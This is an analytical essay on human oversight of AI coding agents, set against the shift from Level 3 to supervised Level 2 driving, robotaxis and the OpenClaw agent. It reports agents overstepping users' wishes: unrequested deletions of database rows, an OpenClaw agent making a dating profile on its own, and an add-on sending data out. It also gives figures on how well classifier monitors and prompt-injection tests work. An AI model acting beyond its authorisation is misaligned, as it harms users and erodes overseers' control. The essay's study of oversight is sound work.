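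*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and whether it is likely to cause trouble later. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain every lapse in review. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The paper warns that a tool that uses past approvals like these to learn which actions to allow in future may treat a user's tiredness as a preference.

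### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic studied the change in users' habits before it changed the default. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the company's API, which other firms use to build their own agents.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

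Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in supervision, with beginners checking each action before it happens and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This may well be true of some users, but interruptions in 9% of turns are weak evidence of close monitoring. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or give it missing technical context. Others happened because Claude was slow or the user already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32). Turns may also last longer when nobody has to approve actions, so interruptions could rise per turn and still fall per hour of work.

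The figures also don't track the same users as they gain experience. Someone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is an unusually keen user and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked without stopping. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

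Anthropic concludes from this that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If the models' ability had been the only limit, they should have jumped in length with each release. Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

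The smooth growth suggests that ability wasn't the only constraint, but it doesn't show that users were too cautious. Anthropic compares its turn lengths with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, and a user has good reason to watch an agent that fails half the time. Anthropic also notes that METR's figure measures how long a person would need, while turn length measures how long the agent ran. The staff may have intervened less because the agent was succeeding more.

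Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells more when agents run longer. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI promote a similar story, that models can do more than people ask of them.

### Testers against a classifier

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a model it calls a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Claude Code can still read files and edit the project folder without review. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the computer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back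 to asking a person.

Auto mode is stricter than Manual mode in one respect. It suspends the broadest standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. This restores a check for programmers who wrote such a rule and forgot about it.

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study in a custom-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

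The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which lets readers work out the full breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this study, people caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and people would still have faced all the interruptions.

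Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' drop might be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

The setting makes it hard to apply the 13.6% to working programmers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people may read a command more carefully when it would wipe their own database. But people also tend to take more care when they know they are being watched, and these commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes often aren't so obvious. Even three times that rate would be far below the classifier's.

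*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from simulations that a guard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer tires. By the testers' figures, a fresh reviewer refuses 17% of dangerous commands and a tired one refuses 5%. Suppose one of the day's actions is dangerous. The guard that sends five hundred always includes it, so the chance of stopping it is 5%. If the guard that sends five includes it 60% of the time and the reviewer is fresh, the chance is 0.6 × 0.17, or about 10%.

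### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using data from customers who had agreed to this use. It had a model grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database, or worse. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

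This is better evidence about actual work than the tester study, but weaker evidence about cause, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where mistakes do more damage. The percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, then 100,000 sessions of each kind would contain 63 serious cases with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, reversing the ranking. Anthropic hasn't published how often it flags each kind.

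The classifier did worse in an earlier test. In March, Anthropic ran it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The August results don't contradict this, but they suggest that few people review actions that carefully.

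The company also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection by trying 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without any review, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the latest Claude models, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves. Automatic review had a clearer effect in Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, where about 137 of 720 attacks succeeded with full access and 42 with OpenAI's version of automatic review. OpenAI has since updated that version.

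All of these figures come from a company that was about to make auto mode its default. Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, accepted that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and asked for more independent confirmation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI calls automatic review a guarantee, because it can make mistakes, particularly under deliberate attack.

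### What approval costs in output

Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes ready for review. If auto mode caused the whole difference, manual approval has a usefulness cost of

1 − 1/1.25 = 20%

This estimate is shaky. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared these users with their own earlier output or with colleagues who stayed in Manual mode. People who switch to auto mode early probably use the agent most, and they might have submitted more changes anyway. Pull requests also vary in size and quality. For ordinary daytime work, asking before each action probably reduces output by less than 20%.

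Asking before each action is a much greater drawback when nobody is there to supervise the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an agent at the self-driving company Nuro that ran from ten at night until five in the morning and produced three pull requests. If it had needed approval for each command, it would have stopped soon after its user went to bed. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

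The effect of the limit also depends on what users would otherwise do. Prompts were taking no time from a programmer who had already switched them off, so auto mode gives that programmer a little more friction and a good deal more protection.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

OpenAI released its own automatic reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, but when the main agent asks to go beyond it, a second agent usually answers in place of the user.

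Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review, which approved them | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, each of the 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted someone, or about one action in 14. With Auto-review, 3 actions did, or one in 3,333. If the agent took an action every ten seconds, it would stop about every two minutes and twenty seconds under manual approval and about every nine hours under Auto-review.

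So the sandbox saves the user 9,280 possible prompts, and the reviewer saves the user another 717. Many of the 9,280 actions would also have needed approval under Claude Code's original rule, since they presumably included edits and ordinary commands. The ratios depend on the work and on how the company sets up the sandbox.

The snapshot measures how much less often Codex interrupts people, not whether the 713 approvals were right. Separately, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had themselves approved. But according to the same article, users approve commands they don't understand, so agreement with them is weak evidence that an approval was right. In OpenAI's constructed test cases, which are more informative, Auto-review refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of those that came from three kinds of prompt injection. OpenAI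 didn't have people judge the same cases, so the results don't show whether replacing people with Auto-review made the decisions worse.

### The defaults in late 2026

Both companies first offered automatic review as an option. Only Anthropic went on to make it the default.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic offers auto mode in Claude Code, first on its Team plan |
| April | OpenAI offers Auto-review in Codex |
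| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Early October | OpenAI stops counting Auto-review against the usage limits of people signed in with a ChatGPT account |
| Late October | Anthropic begins making auto mode the default in most other Claude apps on the same three plans |
| By 12 November | Auto mode is the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

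Hall (2026), in *PSA*, gives the August date, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives the November position. According to the handbook, Claude Code still starts in Manual mode when a script runs it, when developers build on it with Anthropic's toolkit, and when it is configured for American health-privacy law.

In Codex, a person is still the normal reviewer. OpenAI recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users of its desktop app have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can choose it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI四连更！API最高档付费砍半，Auto-review全面免费* (2026) also described manual confirmation as the default when OpenAI made Auto-review free. Well before then, by the end of April, OpenAI's own staff were using Auto-review mode for most of their work in the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens.

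The October extension goes beyond Anthropic's published evidence, which the company says is specifically about Claude Code. Programmers can run code to see if it works, and can usually restore an earlier version. Someone who asks Claude to deal with customers or documents may be unable to test the result that way or take back a message. Anthropic warned in its February study that the move away from approvals might be slower or take another form in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

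### Whether competition removed the rule

Competition gave both companies a reason to reduce the prompts. Customers wanted agents that could work for hours, and a Nuro engineer had begun building an equivalent of auto mode before Anthropic released it. Codex already let its agent edit files without asking, so a programmer tired of Claude Code's prompts could switch to Codex. Anthropic stopped charging for its automatic reviewer in August, and OpenAI did the same two months later.

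But Anthropic released its automatic reviewer first, and when it changed its default in August, its main rival still asked a person and continued to do so in the autumn. This order of events doesn't fit the simple explanation that Anthropic had to drop the rule because a rival had. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic was losing customers over the prompts.

Most of the pressure was visible within Claude Code itself, where users could turn off the approval prompts without leaving the product, and a growing number did. Anthropic may have offered that option because it feared users would otherwise leave, in which case competition was indirectly responsible. Anthropic has published nothing that settles this.

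Meanwhile the rule had stopped protecting most of its users. As a rough estimate, if a quarter of sessions ran without prompts, as in June, and people in the rest refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, the rule would have stopped about 10% of dangerous commands overall (0.75 × 13.6%). If the sessions with prompts moved to auto mode and the others stayed unchanged, the figure would be about 67% (0.75 × 89%).

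The tester study can't support precise numbers for the whole user base, but the gap is wide enough to conclude that, by the summer of 2026, the old default gave most users little protection against dangerous commands. The minority who read their prompts had real protection, and they can keep it by changing one setting if they notice that the default has changed.

Competition probably had more influence on what replaced the rule, since a classifier has the commercial advantage that the agent hardly ever waits. Anthropic could have kept a person in charge but asked less often, with prompts that explained the action's likely effect. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line, which is about the least informative format. The August study therefore compares a classifier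 with people who face many poor prompts. Neither company has published a comparison with people who get fewer, more informative prompts.

The purpose of the rule also matters. If it was meant to catch dangerous commands, Anthropic has replaced a weak check with a better one. But if it was meant to keep the agent from working for hours without anyone involved, that limit is gone, and the time between interruptions has increased nine-fold. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user has moved most of the way from approver to observer.

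### The check-ins worth keeping

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work and wait for the user's approval. The same users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts.

A plan is easier to judge than a command. It describes the whole job in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they had in mind, which they know better than anyone else. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. Users also see plans rarely enough that they haven't learned to approve them without reading.

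*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside that action, because harm can come from several steps that each look acceptable. A user who sees only the last step has little chance of noticing the harm.

The 39% doesn't prove that reviewing plans makes agents safer, though. Many rejections are presumably about taste or technical approach, and a user who asks for a different design hasn't prevented an accident. Users who ask for a plan have also already decided to read it. And a sensible plan can still lead to a dangerous command, since the agent chooses its commands later. Anthropic hasn't run the obvious companion to its tester study, which would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan and measure how many users notice.

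The contrast does show that users still exercise judgement when asked a question they can answer. Claude's own questions are often of this kind. In the February study, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones.

Approving individual actions is still useful in a few cases, even to Vorwerck's customers, whom Anthropic chose because they like auto mode. Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer, uses auto mode for all the code he writes but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the health company Garner set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. "Ultimately,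 you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Anthropic also advises checking high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

In all these cases, a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect someone else. The person probably also knows something a reviewing model doesn't, such as how a colleague will take a blunt comment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that per-action approval is under strain and lists similar alternatives, including reviewing plans before execution, flagging irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent partway. The practitioners' study suggests a simpler change that would help with any prompt, which is to show whether the user could recover from the action.

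Check-ins limited to irreversible actions needn't interrupt people much. In Anthropic's February sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking only about those would mean one prompt per 125 actions, compared with one per 14 for manual approval in OpenAI's snapshot. The comparison is rough because the two samples cover different kinds of work and a model estimated which actions were irreversible. Software engineering also made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample. An agent that mainly emails customers would take irreversible actions far more often, and its user would soon go back to approving prompts without reading them.

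## Limiting the autonomy level or the operating conditions: automated driving

A driver using automated steering, much like a programmer approving an agent's commands, has to watch a system that is usually right and step in when it isn't. Some carmakers have tried to relieve drivers of this job, but only on certain roads, at low speeds and in good weather. Others let the system drive almost anywhere but keep the driver responsible throughout. Mercedes-Benz has offered both kinds of system, but in January 2026 it stopped offering the kind that relieves the driver, for the time being.

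### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an engineering organisation, ranks driving automation from Level 0, where the person does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects the car |
| 3 | Drives itself within set conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
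| 4 | Drives itself within set conditions and needs no rescue | Nothing; the car can be empty |

Carmakers sell their more capable supervised systems as "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", but these are still Level 2. The level depends on who is responsible for watching the road, not on how capable the system is, so a Level 2 system may get through a busy junction where a Level 3 system would not operate.

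Level 3 is hard to build because the person needs time to put down a book and understand the traffic. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), puts this at six seconds or more. A car travels about 107 metres in that time at 40 mph and 217 metres at 81 mph. It has to drive safely over that whole distance even if something has just failed, so it needs backup steering, braking and power. A low speed limit makes this much easier.

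### Drive Pilot and its replacement

Mercedes' Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, became legal in Germany in May 2022 and reached buyers in California and Nevada in late 2023. Bloomberg's *Mercedes-Benz Beat Tesla to Cheap, Hands-Free Driving* (2023) describes a test on a congested motorway in Los Angeles. The person in the driver's seat could watch videos, answer emails or read, but the system worked only on a highway with a solid central divider and at least two lanes each way, on a dry surface, in daylight and at up to 40 mph. In Germany, Mercedes first capped the system's speed at 60 km/h (37 mph) and later raised the cap to 95 km/h.

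To use Drive Pilot, American customers had to buy a car with the right hardware and pay $2,500 a year, according to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class, its flagship saloon, unveiled at the end of January 2026. The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is a Level 2 system that can drive across a city from a parking space to a destination, through junctions and traffic lights, while the driver watches and keeps their hands on the wheel. A companion feature allows hands-free driving on approved American highways at up to 85 mph, again with the driver watching.

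Mercedes will charge $3,950 for three years of the supervised MB.Drive Assist Pro, according to Republic World's *Mercedes Benz To Offer Autonomous Driving Tech for US City Streets* (2026). That is 47% less than three years of Drive Pilot, which cost $7,500.

Mercedes gave two reasons for the change. Its spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company didn't want to offer a system without much benefit to customers when a better one would follow in two or three years. The company also cited American regulation, since a carmaker has to get a Level 3 system approved state by state, as WardsAuto reports. Mercedes is now working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph.

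A rough calculation shows why the benefit was small. Suppose a commuter drives 300 hours a year and spends 30 of them in slow motorway traffic on dry days. Drive Pilot's operating conditions would then remove 90% (1 − 30/300) of the usefulness of an eyes-off system that worked everywhere. The subscription would cost about $83 per hour of free time. If the supervised system worked for 240 of the 300 hours, it would cost about $5.50 per hour. An hour of supervised driving is worth less than an hour of reading, but the difference in value is probably smaller than the fifteenfold difference in price.

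### BMW's decision

BMW soon reached a similar conclusion. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports that BMW planned to drop its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, from the updated 7 Series in April 2026, two years after introducing the system.

| | Personal Pilot (Level 3) | Motorway Assistant (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's eyes | May leave the road | Must stay on the road |
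| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Price | €6,000 | €1,450, including a city assistant |

The €1,450 is what BMW charges on another model, the iX3, and electrive expected the price on the 7 Series to be the same. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that there wasn't enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global. Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, before the system went on sale.

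John Krafcik, a former head of the robotaxi company Waymo, told Reuters that for the carmakers and customers who had tried Level 3, "the juice isn't worth the squeeze".

### Did buyers prefer supervision?

At these prices, buyers of these products would probably rather supervise a car that drives almost anywhere than be free of supervision in a few places, but the evidence is indirect. Neither Mercedes nor BMW has published how many customers subscribed or renewed. When Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot, MB.Drive Assist Pro was on sale only in China. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* reports that Mercedes planned to let selected Californian customers try it in December 2026 and to offer it across the United States in spring 2027. dpa-AFX's *Mercedes-Benz Introduces MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO To Make City Driving Easier From 2027* (2026) reports that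 German customers will be able to order it in the first half of 2027. So hardly any Western buyer has chosen between the two systems at a Mercedes dealer, and the companies were predicting what buyers would want.

The systems also differed in ways other than their limits. Drive Pilot needed lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and Mercedes had trouble getting it. Mercedes ended its contract with the supplier, Luminar, for not meeting the terms, and Luminar later went bankrupt. Dnistran dates the end of the contract to 2024, while Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, dates it to 2025. Although supply trouble might have stopped a product that was selling well, it is unlikely to be the main explanation, because BMW dropped its system too and nobody has reported that BMW had a problem with Luminar.

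Regulation matters more. In much of the world, separate United Nations rules govern Level 3 systems and supervised Level 2 systems. The Level 3 rule now permits speeds of up to 130 km/h, but each country has to write it into national law, and S&P Global lists only a few that have, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. The Level 2 rule is much easier to use, and BMW can offer its Motorway Assistant in 60 countries. A carmaker can therefore spread the cost of a Level 2 system over many more cars. Level 2 systems also cost less to develop. In a McKinsey survey of the industry, a Level 3 system for motorways cost up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities.

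S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable when a Level 3 system is driving, though according to a legal article cited by Reuters, the American position is unclear. Liability gives carmakers a reason to avoid Level 3, or to offer it only under narrow operating conditions. It is partly tied to the limit on autonomy, because a company that tells drivers they needn't watch the road can hardly blame them for not watching. So part of what a carmaker saves by requiring supervision is the cost of its own mistakes, which the customer bears instead.

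The comparison with software agents is also imperfect because the limits weren't all voluntary. Claude Code's modes differ only in permission, whereas Drive Pilot's sensors, according to Bloomberg, couldn't read the road in rain, snow or darkness, so keeping it off the road at night didn't restrict an ability it had. MB.Drive Assist Pro likewise lacks the backup systems it would need to drive without supervision. The two products show which combination of ability and restriction a carmaker could sell in 2026, which is a weaker finding than a test of two limits on the same car.

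Other carmakers still expect to sell Level 3 once it works in a wide enough range of conditions. Ford plans an eyes-off system on affordable electric cars from 2028, and Honda has also announced plans. In October 2026, General Motors confirmed that its system will start on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then spread to its large petrol SUVs and pickups (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). GM gave no date for the wider release.

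### Robotaxis

Robotaxis also have narrow operating conditions, and they have grown quickly. They are Level 4 cars that carry paying passengers without a driver, but only inside an area the company has chosen.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator in the United States. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Data from California's Public Utilities Commission show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in that state alone that month, or about 51,000 a day. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calls September Waymo's busiest month in the state.

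Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars across over 860 square kilometres in the San Francisco area, and about 100 cars across 130 square kilometres in Dallas. The total for all cities with a numerical estimate is at least 3,600 cars. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) of new coverage in five places within a week. That increases its total area by roughly a sixth, based on Bloomberg's estimates.

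Waymo can afford to operate in a narrow area because it saves the cost of a driver. Suppose an hour of a person's time is worth $20. Drive Pilot would then give the commuter with 30 suitable hours a year a benefit of $600, far below the $2,500 subscription. A robotaxi that works 16 hours a day saves 16 × 365 × $20, or about $117,000 a year, which can pay for a lot of sensors and mapping. This saving doesn't prove that Waymo makes money, because it also has other costs. In California, for example, its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

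An area limit is also a bigger problem for a car owner than for a taxi company. A private car has to go wherever its owner goes, and an owner who has paid for automation loses the benefit outside the area where it works. A taxi company can decline a trip that would leave its area, and the passenger can call another taxi. Waymo loses that fare, but the limit doesn't make the trips it accepts any worse. Level 3 has neither advantage, because someone who can drive must still sit behind the wheel.

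Tesla's business fits this pattern. It sells private owners a supervised system, Full Self-Driving, that works on city streets across the country, while its robotaxis operate only in selected places. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA (2026)). The regulator is examining how Tesla certified that they meet safety standards. In October it also opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which it estimates number about 1,000, break the speed limit in school zones (NHTSA (2026)), but it hasn't ruled on the claim. If the petition is right, it shows that limiting the area where a car can do harm doesn't ensure that the car drives well there.

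Restricting a system to narrow operating conditions seems commercially viable when it replaces a paid worker and the operator can choose its jobs. A system with these limits is hard to sell to someone who has to be present anyway and needs it to work everywhere.

### When the driver stops watching

Supervised systems won on price and coverage, but their safety depends on the driver's attention. In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. In each crash, a Ford hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at over 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

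The first crash, in San Antonio in February 2024, killed the driver of a stopped Honda. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs where the Ford driver was looking during the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
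| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver watched the road for one second out of five, but Ford's camera system classified him as attentive. It gave a warning only after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count. Over the last 30 seconds, he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds, even though the car warned him twice.

A week later in Philadelphia, a drunk driver who was probably using her phone hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both of their drivers. When investigators had someone sit in the same position in an identical car and hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the camera recorded that person as looking through the windscreen.

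Attention mattered so much because Ford designed BlueCruise's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, since the system might brake needlessly if its sensors mistook a sign or a bridge for a car. Ford also told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the separate emergency braking system to react in such conditions. That left only the driver to notice the stopped car. Moments before each crash, the driver ahead had noticed the stopped car and swerved around it.

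Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which is mostly about how Ford designed the system to work.

Two crashes can't show how often attention lapses, and a drunk driver is dangerous in any car, but other research also suggests that drivers pay less attention when using Level 2 systems. They look away for longer and do other things more often than when they drive themselves. In a survey of owners of three makes, the share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by make. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy cites a 2024 study in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found moments to do something else. She avoids the automatic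 steering in her own car because she knows she would get distracted.

Improving a car's automation can make its driver less attentive. In one comparison cited by the NTSB, drivers did considerably more unrelated things while using a carmaker's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption than its older one. This resembles the fatigue among people who approve an agent's commands, but a driver may have only a second or two to catch a mistake.

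It is less clear whether supervised systems cause more crashes overall. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with Level 2 systems to similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The Level 2 cars didn't crash less often, so the institute considers such systems a convenience rather than a safety feature. But the cars were Nissans from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so newer systems may perform differently.

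Crash reports to the regulator don't settle the question either. Tesla accounts for 2,439 of the incidents reported between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Much of the gap between Tesla and other manufacturers is probably due to differences in how companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars usually alert the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum.

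The NTSB's findings show a difference in how the limits work, but they can't show that Drive Pilot was safer, because the NTSB didn't compare BlueCruise with a Level 3 system. Drive Pilot's software checked the road and the speed, so a careless driver couldn't get around its limits. A supervision requirement depends on the driver, and the car can only estimate whether the driver is complying. Ford uses both methods. It confines hands-free driving to certain mapped motorways, a restriction the NTSB praised, but it lets the hands-on version run on most roads with clear lane markings at up to 113 mph.

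Carmakers could monitor drivers more strictly. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, a car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds at a stretch or for ten seconds in any thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver was well over the ten-second limit, and none of his last three looks at the road would have reset the count. The NTSB wants American regulators to require something similar. It also points to designs that keep the driver involved, such as a car that lets the driver share the steering and holds the lane a little less precisely. Drivers of such cars pay more attention, but this only works if they keep their hands on the wheel.

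Interruptions make a system less useful, though. In November 2026, a tester of the hands-free highway feature complained in Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* that the car often required him to put his hands back on the wheel when little was happening. After he overrode the system, he often had to wait 10 to 20 seconds before he could let go again. On the same drive, the car failed to detect a vehicle approaching fast in the next lane and began to move into its path, so he had to grab the wheel.

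## Whether competition removes voluntary limits

Carmakers retreated from Level 3 driving under rules that barred them from selling an eyes-off car with no limits. No similar rules restricted software agents, and in early 2026 an agent with very few limits became popular within weeks. If competition removes voluntary limits, there should be evidence of it in the months that followed.

### OpenClaw

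OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger started as a weekend project in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and relies on a language model from an outside company. IBM's *OpenClaw* describes it as an assistant that manages email, updates calendars, runs commands, keeps its memory between sessions, and acts without waiting for a request. Many other products at the time restricted at least one of these abilities.

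Willison noted that by 15 February 2026, OpenClaw had 600 code contributors and 196,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports about 388,000 stars by 26 August and calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars measure interest rather than use, and nobody has published how many people run OpenClaw every day.

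Reports of trouble came almost as quickly. Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party OpenClaw add-on and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his agent to explore what it could do and later discovered that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches. One of the project's maintainers warned that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. These are single cases, and there is no public count of how often OpenClaw does damage.

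Some employers banned OpenClaw. On 26 January, Jason Grad, head of the web-proxy company Massive, told his 20 employees to keep it off all company hardware before any of them had installed it, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. Libero's *Perché Meta vuole bandire OpenClaw*, which retells a Wired story, reports that a Meta executive told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Libero adds that Meta had tried and failed to buy OpenClaw, so security may not have been the only motive. In March, Chinese authorities warned banks and government agencies not to install it on office computers, according to Banker's *Пекин предупреждава банки и агенции да не използват OpenClaw AI* (2026).

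Yet several of those who restricted OpenClaw also wanted to profit from it. Less than a month after the ban, Massive released a product that lets OpenClaw agents browse the web through its service. In China, Tencent and JD.com were building applications on it while some local governments offered subsidies to firms that used it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, and by May the company was testing its own version internally. The bans covered an organisation's own machines, where the organisation itself would have suffered any damage.

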